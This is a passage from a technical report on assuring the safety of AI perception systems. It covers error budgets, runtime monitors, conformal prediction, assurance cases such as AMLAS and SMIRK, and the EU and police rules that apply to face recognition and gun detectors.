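$\beta$ is usually set by judgement. For hardware, IEC 61508 has a checklist in which measures such as separate cables and different technologies lower $\beta$, and the result for sensors is normally between 1% and 10%. Nobody has a validated checklist for two people who look at the same picture, and 10% may be far too low for them. If half of their failures had a shared cause, the two reviewers would let through 15 false alerts a year, only half as many as one reviewer would. The 1% failure rate assumed for each reviewer is also optimistic, given how many false matches the volunteers in the face-matching experiments accepted.

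The budget must also include routes that bypass the checks. If one false alert in 1,000 reaches the police by a route like the principal's phone call, that adds three wrongful stops a year, however good the reviewers are. The shared causes produce the same number, but the bypass routes are probably cheaper to fix.

To get from 3.2 to 0.1, the district could make the detector less sensitive, cutting false alerts from 3,000 to about 90 a year, but it would then miss more guns. The district could also add a check that uses different information, such as a staff member who views the pupil through another camera. If this person let through 3% of the remaining false alerts, and failed for unrelated reasons, the district would just meet its target. But each added reviewer can also dismiss a real gun. If two reviewers each wrongly dismiss 5% of real guns, independently of each other, together they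 dismiss nearly 10%. The district therefore needs a second budget, for missed guns.

### From a system target to an error rate per image

Pai works through the whole derivation for a camera on a taxiing aircraft. The software looks for No Entry signs and warns the crew if the aircraft is about to enter a prohibited airport area.

Because pilots also watch for the signs, an earlier safety assessment had rated failure of the warning as minor, which in aviation permits one failure per 1,000 flight hours. Engineers divided this allowance among the parts of the system using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to the unwanted event. After adjusting for an average of two signs per flight, they allowed the recogniser a 2 in 10,000 probability of missing a sign.

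The system collects 12 images and confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least six. The number of images follows from the speed of the aircraft, which taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second and must detect the sign from 85 metres away. By a rough calculation, the aircraft travels about 66 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and the braking, which leaves 1.2 seconds to collect the images.

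If each image has the same miss probability $p$ and the misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign is the probability of at least seven misses in 12 images:

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

This equals 2 in 10,000 when $p$ is about 12.4%. Pai allows a margin and requires a miss rate of at most 10% per image. A network that just meets this requirement could be part of a system that misses only about 5 signs in 100,000.

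Nearly all of this improvement comes from assuming independence. By the same formula, a miss rate of 2% per image would give fewer than one missed sign in a billion, which is not credible. Images taken a tenth of a second apart show the same sign in the same light. If the network either detected a sign in all 12 images or missed it in all 12, the system would miss 10% of signs, 500 times the target. If one sign in 1,000 were so faded that the network always missed it, those signs alone would put the system's miss rate at five times the target, while raising the network's average miss rate per image by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

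Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He defends the formula for setting requirements but says engineers must not use it to show that a system meets them. For that, they have to test with realistic, dependent sequences. This is reasonable as long as the testers also check the requirement for whole signs. His argument that random errors are the worst tolerable case is less convincing, because a network with a 10% miss rate can meet the per-image requirement and still miss far too many signs when its errors cluster.

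His estimate of the test data has a similar catch. He calculates that testers need 26,393 images to establish the error rate within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9% confidence, but the images must be independent, so 12 pictures of the same sign don't count as 12 images.

The derivation also assumes that the camera works, that the images arrive intact and in order, and that nothing else at the airport looks like a No Entry sign. It leaves out false detections, so Pai calls the requirements too optimistic. An earlier analysis of the same system used a different formula and a threshold of five detections, and allowed a miss rate of 19%. The choice of model can therefore nearly double the permitted error rate.

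### Safeguards around the recogniser

Because the recogniser is hard to assure, designers often try to make safety depend on something else. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) write in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that systems with machine learning typically need a design that takes safety responsibility away from the learned part. They describe layers of supervision, some of which may also use machine learning, with a simple conventional mechanism as the last line of defence. Ideally, the other layers work well enough that this mechanism never has to act.

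For a robot, this mechanism can be a light curtain or a laser scanner that stops the arm when anything enters its reach, without having to distinguish a worker from a box. Using a separate sensor of a different type reduces the shared failures that the beta-factor model represents. For example, low sun that blinds a camera does not affect a pressure mat. Independent sensors only help while they can trigger a response, and in Tempe, Uber had switched off Volvo's braking system during automated driving.

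#### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks each proposed action before the machine carries it out. In *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), the monitor can authorise, modify or block the action, switch to a fallback, or refer the action to a person. The paper focuses mainly on silent failures, in which a machine acts confidently on a wrong picture of the world without triggering an alarm.

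One of his examples is a warehouse robot that approaches an obstacle at 1.2 metres per second. The distance it needs to stop is

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m,$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\tau$ the delay before it brakes (0.25 seconds), $a$ its braking deceleration (1.6 m/s²) and $m$ a safety margin (0.2 metres). The result is 0.95 metres. If something blocks the sensor's view and the robot can be sure of only 0.8 metres of clear space, the monitor must intervene, even if the recogniser is confident that the aisle is empty. By the same formula, slowing to one metre per second would be enough.

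The monitor must track the age and reliability of its information. If it accepts an outdated map, it will approve the same collision as the recogniser. The proposal comes from Or, who runs a company and based it on a literature review, not an experiment. The stopping-distance rule is ordinary physics and needs no further proof, but his idea of a general monitor for every kind of robot still needs to be proven.

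#### Unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor uses out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews the methods and distinguishes several gaps, using the example of a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions for which a European car was designed. A rare European sign is within them, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign despite having enough examples. Conditions can also change, as when someone trains a camera system on daytime pictures and then uses it at night.

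A detector of unfamiliar inputs could warn a school that a camera lens has fogged up. It is less likely to flag the identical twin of a wanted man or a crisp packet that looks like a gun, because those images are not unusual. Hodge and colleagues also stress that developers must plan what happens after a warning. A robot can respond by stopping, but a warning is useless if nobody has time to act on it. Schneider and colleagues mention a similar doubt about cars that hand control back to the driver, who may need more time to take over than the car's sensors can provide.

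#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a stated rate. Suppose a developer wants the set to omit the right label at most 5% of the time and has 999 pictures with known contents. The software scores how badly the true label fits each picture, and the developer takes the 950th smallest score as the limit. For a new picture, the software returns every label whose score is within the limit. If it returns "gun or umbrella" instead of just "gun", that is a good reason to ask a person.

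If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. This guarantee holds regardless of how the software works.

But the 95% guarantee is an average over all pictures. If fewer than 1% of alerts show a real gun, a system could leave "gun" out of its answer for all of those alerts and still meet the guarantee. The developer can calibrate separately on pictures of guns, but then needs at least 19 realistic ones for an error limit of 5%, and at least 999 for a limit of 0.1%.

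The guarantee also fails when the new pictures come from a different source. Patel and Jung, who chose their thresholds by a related method, also applied a threshold chosen for one car detector to another that had been trained separately. The threshold accepted about 8% of the wrong detections from the detector it was chosen for and about 25% of those from the other, even though the second detector's uncertainty scores separated right from wrong detections better. Anyone who retrains or replaces a detector should therefore calibrate again. This takes a lot of data. A limit of 1% requires at least about 300 independent recordings, and Patel and Jung had about ten in rain.

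#### Perception contracts

A perception contract states how wrong the recogniser may be in each situation without making the whole system unsafe. The recogniser's real errors must stay within the stated bounds, and the controller must keep the system safe for any error within them. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses such a contract in reverse while a car is driving. From the measured distance to the car ahead, the method calculates which true distances could have produced that measurement, and the car then acts as if the most dangerous of them were true.

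Simulator tests covered 54 combinations of three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. The car was safe in all 54 when it had perfect information, but in only nine, all in clear weather, when it used real recognition software. In the other 45, it either left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and added an average of 2.8% to the journey time.

In the remaining 12, the true situation lay outside the range that the contract allowed. The proof of safety applies only if that range always contains the true situation, but the range was learned from data and contained it in only 91.2% of test cases. Three steering methods used the same recognition software, yet nine of the 12 failures occurred with one method and none with another. Testing the recognition software alone would not have revealed this difference. The bad weather was deliberately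 extreme, so the 73% success rate is not an estimate for ordinary roads.

### Systems with no safe state

Several of these safeguards depend on having a harmless action to fall back on, and an air-defence crew has none. Perception contracts have the same problem, because they require ranking situations from less to more dangerous. A car can assume that the vehicle ahead is closer than it looks and brake, but a crew that is unsure about an aircraft has no equivalent assumption. A conformal prediction of "friend or enemy" would accurately reflect the uncertainty, but it wouldn't help the crew decide.

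Independent information, such as the carrier's flight schedule or a radio call, remains useful because it reduces both errors. A monitor that checks the evidence instead of blocking the action is also valuable. For example, a ship could regularly send its identification signal to an aircraft it knows to be friendly. If no reply appears on the screen, the crew learns that a missing reply from other aircraft is not evidence about them, before it has to rely on one.

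Graded responses suit these systems well, provided there is an action that protects against an enemy and does little harm to a friend. Decoys and jamming can divert some missiles and will not kill the crew of a friendly jet. But they may fail, and using them first can use up the time needed to launch an interceptor. Schneider and colleagues argue more generally that a system should assess the current risk and adapt to it, instead of always assuming the worst. A ship's system could then require more evidence before firing while the ship's own aircraft are returning, and less when no aircraft are expected.

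Permission to fire can expire like a gun alert. If it lapses after a few seconds unless renewed, the crew has to check the latest information again, and an old identification can't lead to a launch by default. The interval has to be long enough for the crew to complete a justified launch, so expiry offers little protection against a missile that is already close. A cancellation must go straight to whoever controls the launch, because a few seconds isn't enough time to pass it along a chain of people.

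A brief delay is less dangerous for a school than for a ship, but it can still cause harm. Police could set out as soon as a reviewer validates an alert, while someone else watches the live camera and updates them by radio. They would lose no time if the gun were real, and if it were not, they could find out before they arrived and the pupil might never know they were coming.

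## Assurance cases: arguing that a whole system is safe enough

A school district may have a limit on wrongful armed stops, test results for its gun detector and a dispatcher who reviews every alert. Someone still has to decide whether these make the system safe enough to switch on. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can check it. Engineers call it a safety case when it deals only with safety.

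In an assurance case for a robot arm that stacks boxes behind a light curtain, the claim could be that the arm will not strike anyone who enters its work area. The context specifies the arm, the site and the kind of work that the claim covers. The argument is that the claim follows from two smaller ones: that the curtain detects everyone who enters, and that the arm stops before they can reach it. The evidence might be the results of 500 test entries into the work area and measurements of the arm's stopping time. The case should also list doubts that could defeat the claim, such as whether someone could already be inside when the arm restarts.

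A reviewer can challenge the evidence, for example by asking whether the testers used the same type of curtain that the plant uses. Even if the evidence is sound, the claim may not follow from it, because test results from 500 people who walked in upright are a poor guide to what happens when someone crawls under the lowest beam. The context may also be too narrow. The man who died in Goseong had come to check the robot, so a case that covered only normal production would not have applied to him. The reviewer can also look for a direct counterexample, such as an injury recorded in the plant's accident book.

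Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *I came, I saw, I certified*, call such gaps assurance deficits and point out that researchers have no agreed way to classify them, so a method for finding them may miss whole categories. Researchers like to draw assurance cases as diagrams that connect claims to evidence, but industry typically writes them as ordinary text. Text is easier to write, but a missing step is harder to spot in a long document. Even a preliminary safety case for airport surface surveillance ran to 200 pages.

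### AMLAS, stage by stage

Software that learns from examples needs extra steps, because nobody writes down the rules it follows. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method developed at the University of York. Each stage must produce evidence and part of the argument.

1. Scope. The team takes the safety requirements for the whole system and works out which of them depend on the learned component. For example, a car's detector may have to identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres away. The evidence consists of descriptions of the system, the component and its surroundings, and a list of the requirements that the component must meet.
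2. Safety requirements. The team turns these into something measurable. "In the correct position" might mean that the box the software draws around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger than necessary. The evidence is the list of measurable requirements, with expert reviews or simulations to show that meeting them would make the component safe enough.
3. Data. The examples must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for detecting kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly (93.6%) from male patients. This stage produces justified data requirements, three separate sets of data, a log of how the team made them, and the results of checks on them.
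4. Model learning. Developers train several candidates on the first set of data and compare them on the second. They must keep the chosen model, the test results and a log that explains decisions such as where they set the threshold.
5. Verification. People who are sufficiently independent of the developers try to break the model with the third set of data. Developers must not see this set, because they could fix the particular pictures that fail without fixing the underlying weakness. The evidence is a result for every requirement and a log that shows how the team kept the data secret.
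6. Deployment. The team installs the model in the real system and tests the whole in realistic scenarios. The evidence is the results of these tests and a log of the errors to expect, so that the designers can plan a response to each. If a detector works only in daylight, for example, the car might have to return control to the driver at dusk.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the verifiers find that the detector fails in low sun, the developers may need more pictures taken in that light, or the requirements may have to exclude operating in it.

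AMLAS covers only the learned component, and its argument explicitly assumes that the safety requirements of the whole system are correct. Hawkins and colleagues do tell the team to consider human oversight and automation bias in the first stage. But even if a gun detector had a flawless AMLAS case, a principal's text message could still bring armed police to a harmless pupil unless the case for the whole system dealt with the message.

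### SMIRK, a case that anyone can inspect

The fullest public example is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides the system's software, 185 gigabytes of images and a complete safety case for its recognition component.

The operating conditions are deliberately easy. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, on a clear day with the sun overhead and no dirt on the sensors. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

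When the radar calculates that the car will hit something within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector rejects images unlike the training data, and a set of rules rejects impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power. The two hazards are missing a pedestrian and braking for something else, called "ghost braking". The team considered ghost braking much harder for the driver to control, because a driver can brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot counteract unwanted braking.

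The verifiers tested the component on about 209,000 images of subjects absent from the training data: a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
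| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone made too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector solved this, but misses within 50 metres became about 18 times as common. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component with its anomaly detector meets every requirement.

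Their tables also give a reviewer grounds to disagree. The last row sets a limit of 3%, but the requirement as they first state it allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, so 2.3% fails the original requirement.

The averages also hide a problem with the construction worker. After the anomaly detector was added, the component missed the woman 87 times instead of 74, and the worker 2,600 times instead of 54. The training images showed only people in casual or business clothes, so the anomaly detector probably rejected his work clothes as unfamiliar. The design of the test implies that about a third of the images within 50 metres show him. If so, the complete component missed him in 8–9% of them, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues published a detailed breakdown by distance only for children, whom they considered the most difficult group.

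A reviewer could also ask why finding 93% of pedestrians is safe enough. The figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked that it worked for SMIRK in the simulator, but that check doesn't show that people would accept the remaining risk.

The whole system then went through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. It began to brake at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a woman started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. This still counted as a pass because the system was only required to start braking.

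Borg and colleagues acknowledge many other gaps. SMIRK is not designed to detect people who are sitting or lying on the road. The component missed pedestrians in 22% of the images in which they were partly hidden. At close range the anomaly detector could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person, so SMIRK does not use it within ten metres. The simulated scenery hardly varies, whereas a real road has many things that a detector might mistake for a pedestrian. The team's industrial partners also worried about liability, so the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what.

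SMIRK's detector is out of date, but its safety case is still useful because readers can trace a claim to the data and find errors like these. Few later publications allow this. Sivakumar and colleagues complain that researchers who propose new methods for safety cases often don't publish a complete case. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to software that learns by trial and error which actions to take. Its example is a vehicle that must reach a goal, spend little time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The extension brings AMLAS closer to systems that decide how to move, but the paper focuses on what differs from AMLAS and leaves out many details, so it doesn't replace SMIRK as a worked example.

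### Showing which conditions the tests covered

Situation coverage means listing the combinations of conditions that matter and recording which ones the testers tried. Otherwise, a verifier could report a million successful tests without revealing that they all took place at noon.

Shahbeigi and colleagues propose the approach for damaged or dirty car cameras. They first ask experts which problems change the picture. They then give each problem two or three states, such as no scratch, a light scratch or a heavy one, and note which problems tend to occur together. Six problems that arise from using the car give 144 combinations, and removing the unrealistic ones leaves 108.

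The same approach works for conditions outside the camera. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector for 43 kinds of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A check might show that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.

However, one successful test per combination is weak evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 5% of signs in one combination, testers need 59 independent trials without a miss. Doing this for every combination would take almost a million trials. Developers therefore have to choose which combinations matter most, a problem that Shahbeigi and colleagues leave for future work. Their paper is a proposal and contains no test results.

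Situation coverage also accounts only for the conditions someone thought to include. SMIRK's designers varied the pedestrian's speed, direction and distance across 616 scenarios for each figure, but used only one kind of weather. A school's list could include every lighting condition and distance and still leave out the objects pupils hold.

### An outline for a school's cameras

Police face recognition and weapon detection have test reports, service records and written procedures, but no full assurance case for either, from a police force or a vendor, is widely known. The following outline is an illustration with invented targets and does not describe any district's actual case.

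The top claim is that the camera system leads to an armed stop of an unarmed person no more than once in ten years, and that police respond to at least 80% of the guns visible to the cameras. The context is a named set of schools, cameras and software versions, with trained reviewers on duty and no more than 3,000 false alerts a year.

| Supporting claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that exists |
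|---|---|---|
| Recognition: the software detects 95% of visible guns and stays within 3,000 false alerts a year | Tests with dummy guns on the district's own cameras, in a full range of light, distances and angles; alert logs | Baltimore County's rough alert counts and ZeroEyes' count of detections, but little on missed guns |
| Checking: reviewers approve 90% of real guns and at most one false alert in 60,000 | Planted real and false alerts; evidence that the reviewers do not share the same blind spots | Experiments on matching faces, and a few individual cases such as Kenwood |
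| Communication: cancelled alerts lead to no more than one armed stop in 20 years | Drills that try every route to the police, including screenshots and phone calls; timed logs | The investigation of Kenwood, which found a failure, and the district's report that it has retrained staff |
| Police response: officers check the alert's status and look at the picture before they draw weapons | Exercises, dispatch logs and body-camera video | Allegations in the Kenwood lawsuit that officers did not look |
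| Correction: officers quickly release anyone they stop by mistake, and the district fixes the cause | Times until release, a log of near misses, and checks that each repair works | One outside investigation, whose recommendations the district accepted |

The numbers have to be consistent. One false alert in 60,000 is 0.05 a year, and one armed stop in 20 years because of a cancelled alert is another 0.05, so together they use up the allowance of 0.1. Detecting 95% of guns and approving 90% of those detections gives about 86%, which leaves some room for communication failures.

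The checking claim is the hardest to support with direct tests. Showing a failure rate of one in 60,000 with 95% confidence would take about 180,000 planted false alerts without a mistake, or 60 years' worth at 3,000 a year. The district would instead have to test each check separately and then argue that the checks fail independently, so a reviewer should concentrate on that argument.

The Kenwood incident does not by itself disprove the top claim, because a system that averages one wrongful armed stop every ten years still has about a 10% chance of causing at least one in any given year. But the incident exposed a route to the police that bypassed the reviewers. Until the district shows that it has closed that route, anyone assessing the case has good reason to reject the communication claim, however low the estimated rate of wrongful stops.

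Doubts about individual claims also add up. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the five supporting claims, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 77% ($0.95^5$). The existing evidence does not justify confidence near 95% in most of these claims. This does not prove that such a system is dangerous, but a district that relied on this evidence would be accepting a risk it had not measured.

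### Do assurance cases make anything safer?

Nancy Leveson, whose work underlies the STPA method, has objected that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She thinks analysts should try to show that it is unsafe. A vendor with a contract at stake, or a district that has already paid for the cameras, has a reason to stop looking for problems once the safety case seems complete.

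The usual reply is to have an independent reviewer with enough time and technical knowledge challenge the case. Writing the doubts into the case also helps, because an author then has to answer each one or leave it visibly open. Neither measure works if the reviewer looks at the wrong part. SMIRK's two formal inspections covered the requirements and the data specification and took place before the main tests, so they could not have caught the problem with the construction worker.

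Borg and colleagues used a technique that gives some idea of what reviewers have missed. Each reviewer first inspects the document alone. If one finds $n_1$ faults, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, a simple version of the method estimates the total as

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one reviewer finds ten faults, the other finds eight, and four of these are the same, the estimated total is 20. The reviewers have found 14 different faults, so about six probably remain. The formula assumes that they search independently. If both have the same training and overlook the same kind of fault, the estimate will be too low.

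A more serious objection is that writing the case can replace the work of making the system safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Engineers had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft in the years before the crash, but many of those involved assumed that it was safe because it had flown for decades, and the case became a paperwork exercise that left many hazards unresolved. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger.

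Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand and focused on the real risks, and he suggested calling them "risk cases". His advice is difficult to follow for software that learns from examples. Even SMIRK, with one empty road and one pedestrian, required the 34 documents, data sets and other items that AMLAS prescribes. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest automating more of the work, which would reduce the cost and prevent some clerical errors, but would also make it easier to produce a long, convincing document that nobody has thought about.

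The third objection is that the world changes after the engineers have finished their argument. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of American workshops, that autonomous systems work in surroundings that have no clear boundaries, can change suddenly and may include adversaries. They conclude that assurance holds only in its intended context and is not "once and for all". A school's assurance case could fail if the vendor updates the software, the school opens a new entrance or the drama club rehearses with replica guns.

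This is a good reason to keep reviewing a case after the system is approved, but not to do without one. Hodge and colleagues want the operator to maintain the case for as long as the system is in use. They also want the system to keep checking whether it still meets its requirements and to log anything that would invalidate the case's argument. For a school, a log entry showing that a cancelled alert reached a dispatcher would count against the communication claim even if no officer had set out.

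Someone must also have the power to act on such an entry. The district could decide beforehand to suspend the principal's access to the pictures after one of these failures and, after a second, to stop the cameras' alerts from going to the police until an outside reviewer has accepted the repair. A camera might detect a real gun while the alerts are suspended, so the case should state how staff would call for help without the system, and the district should test that procedure too.

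## Standards, certificates and laws: what compliance shows

A school district that asks a vendor for proof of safety is more likely to receive a certificate or a government designation than an assurance case. Certificates and designations can be useful because some checking has usually been done. But most cover only part of the path from sensor to action, and no product certificate would have covered the part that failed at Kenwood.

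### Robots and the sensors that stop them

Industrial robots have the most complete set of standards. IEC 61496 covers sensors that stop a machine when someone comes too close, such as light curtains and laser scanners. For a scanner that guards an area of floor, testers check whether it detects a dark cylinder 70 millimetres thick, roughly the width of a lower leg, and how quickly it signals the machine to stop. They also check that a fault inside the scanner triggers a stop. IEC TS 62998 covers newer kinds of sensor and combinations of sensors, and requires the manufacturer to show how conditions such as fog, dust and sunlight affect detection.

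The stop itself comes under ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot and its second the complete installation. The company that installs the robot must place the sensor far enough away that nobody can walk up to the arm before it stops. In its simplest form, the calculation in a related standard, ISO 13855, is

$$S = KT + C,$$

where $S$ is the minimum distance, $K$ is walking speed (1.6 metres per second), $T$ is the time from detection to standstill, and $C$ allows for someone reaching past the sensor. If $T$ is 0.6 seconds and $C$ is 0.85 metres, the distance is 1.81 metres. If the plant then fits a heavier gripper and the arm takes half a second longer to stop, the distance rises to 2.61 metres. The scanner's certificate remains valid, but a worker can now reach the arm while it is moving.

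Some cameras and radars are certified, as well as light curtains and scanners. SICK's safeVisionary2, a camera that measures distance, is rated at performance level c, and Inxpect's safety radars are rated at level d. These ratings limit how often a fault may disable the protection, but they do not measure how often the devices detect workers who crouch or lie down.

Neither product has to recognise a person, just as a light curtain does not. The camera reacts to anything that enters a set zone, and the radar reacts to anything that moves. This makes certification much easier, because the sensor cannot put someone in the wrong category. But the arm also stops for boxes that are supposed to be there, so manufacturers have a reason to want software that can tell people from boxes.

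### Safety components that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will cover such software from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must assess the risks of a machine's intended use and of any misuse they could reasonably foresee. The regulation's definition of operators includes people who maintain or repair a machine, so the assessment has to cover them as well as production workers.

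Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories that an outside body must assess, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Devices that detect people are on a second list. Their manufacturers can do the assessment themselves if they follow harmonised standards, which the EU accepts as a way to show compliance.

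It is unclear which list applies to a detector that was trained once and then frozen. "Self-evolving" suggests software that keeps changing in use. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the term covers trained models generally, because the evolution took place during training. This reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words, and it would bring more work to certifiers such as Intertek. However, Intertek is right that freezing a model does not make its behaviour easier to predict.

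The dispute may matter less for now than it seems. Harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP. A manufacturer of a product on the second list would therefore probably need an outside assessment too.

The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of requirements for learned safety components, on top of those in the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved the AI requirements into machinery law instead. The European Commission must write them so that they apply by 2 August 2028. Until they apply, for up to 18 months, a learned safety component will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general requirements but not the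 detailed ones for AI.

The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. The provider must intend the software to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A vendor might avoid the stricter rules by selling a person-detecting camera as a way to keep warehouse traffic flowing, even if workers come to rely on it for protection.

Full compliance does not prove that a machine is safe. The Machinery Regulation requires national authorities to act against a product that endangers people even if it meets every requirement, and to withdraw it from sale if necessary. The regulation does not apply to weapons, most road vehicles, or machinery specially designed for the police or the military.

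### General standards for AI and safety

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469), published in January 2024, gives engineers guidance on using AI in safety functions. It covers AI inside a safety function, such as a vision model that stops a robot, and conventional safeguards around equipment that AI controls, such as a light curtain around the same robot. It also covers AI as a tool for designing safety functions. As a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements, so a certifier cannot certify a product against it.

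A successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to fill this gap. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is to contain the requirements, and the series also covers how security threats can affect safety, according to BSI, the British standards body. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its ISO/IEC comment period closed in April 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, published for carmakers in December 2024, extends the standards for faults and for the shortcomings of fault-free systems to software that learns. It calls for evidence about the training data, the tests and the overall safety argument. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers more of the action chain. It calls for an independently assessed safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle, including its braking, its maintenance and its encounters with pedestrians. But it sets no maximum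 crash rate, so the result depends on how good the argument and the assessor are. It is also meant for vehicles that drive without human supervision, whereas Uber's test car in Tempe had a human supervisor.

### Face recognition under the EU's AI Act

Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists these as searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, and searching for suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Eurasia Review's opinion article *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* points out that police may not make a decision with harmful legal effects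 for someone based solely on the system's output.

Face recognition that the Act permits, whether live or on stored pictures, generally counts as high-risk. Its providers will have to manage risks, keep logs and declare how accurate the system is. An outside body assesses compliance, unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards and chooses to assess itself. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. A police force would still have to work out how many false alerts to expect with its own watchlist and crowd.

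Article 14(5), as reproduced by the compliance software company Blue Note Logic, prohibits anyone from acting on an identification until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it. It does not require the two people to have different information.

The rule also has a large exception, because EU or national law can waive it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where two checks would be disproportionate. The police could then arrest someone after one person had checked the match, while a shop might need two people to confirm a match before turning a customer away.

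None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The Omnibus moved the starting date for face recognition to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that buys face recognition in 2026 could therefore use it for more than three years before the two-person rule applies.

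Most access gates fall outside the EU's high-risk category, because the European Commission's draft excludes systems that verify a claimed identity and those in which people knowingly present themselves to a sensor. One of the draft's examples is a power plant gate that compares each face with everyone on the list of authorised staff, but Britain's NPSA advises against relying on such a search at a sensitive site. NPSA recommends requiring a card as well, so that the system compares the face with only one record.

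### Are gun detectors high-risk?

The draft generally excludes software that looks for weapons or listens for gunshots. Software that looks for weapons uses no biometric data, and weapon detection is not among the police uses that the Act lists. The draft also excludes software that detects a posture suggesting that someone is holding a weapon, which is close to what the software at Kenwood reacted to, according to the inspector general.

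According to the European Commission, a system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. Software that a school adds to its existing cameras is unlikely to qualify. A system that dispatched the police by itself might fall into a separate category for emergency dispatch, but one that sends pictures to reviewers probably would not.

The Commission seems to have read the list correctly, and the problem is more with the list. According to the draft guidelines, the police categories mainly cover AI that is applied directly to people or can materially influence decisions. A picture of a pupil who appears to be holding a gun can influence a police decision more than most face matches do. The guidelines are still open for consultation, but changing the list would require a further legal act.

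### Rules for police

The 2024 Detroit settlement regulates the step from a match to an arrest. It restricts photo line-ups and bars detectives from seeking a warrant based only on a face-search lead and a resulting line-up identification. They must document independent evidence and have a supervisor review it, according to Eurasia Review. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

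The settlement binds only Detroit's police, but people can be arrested in one state on a warrant from another. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in Oklahoma in 2021 on a Maryland warrant that followed a false match, and her lawyers say she spent six months in jail. Detroit's rule would not have helped her even if Oklahoma's police had followed it, because Maryland had already issued the warrant.

The Western Australia Police Force, which is trialling live facial recognition, says an alert "is not, by itself, grounds to arrest or exercise powers". Officers must confirm the person's identity and establish a lawful basis for intervening, Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* reports. An officer of at least superintendent rank approves each deployment after considering the location, the kinds of people on the list, and whether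 the use is necessary and proportionate. The police wrote the rule, approve the deployments and are evaluating the trial, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

The two rules suit different tasks. Officers with a valid warrant need only confirm that they have the right person. But if a face search has suggested a name for an unknown thief, they also need evidence that this person committed the theft, so confirming Angela Lipps's identity would not have helped her.

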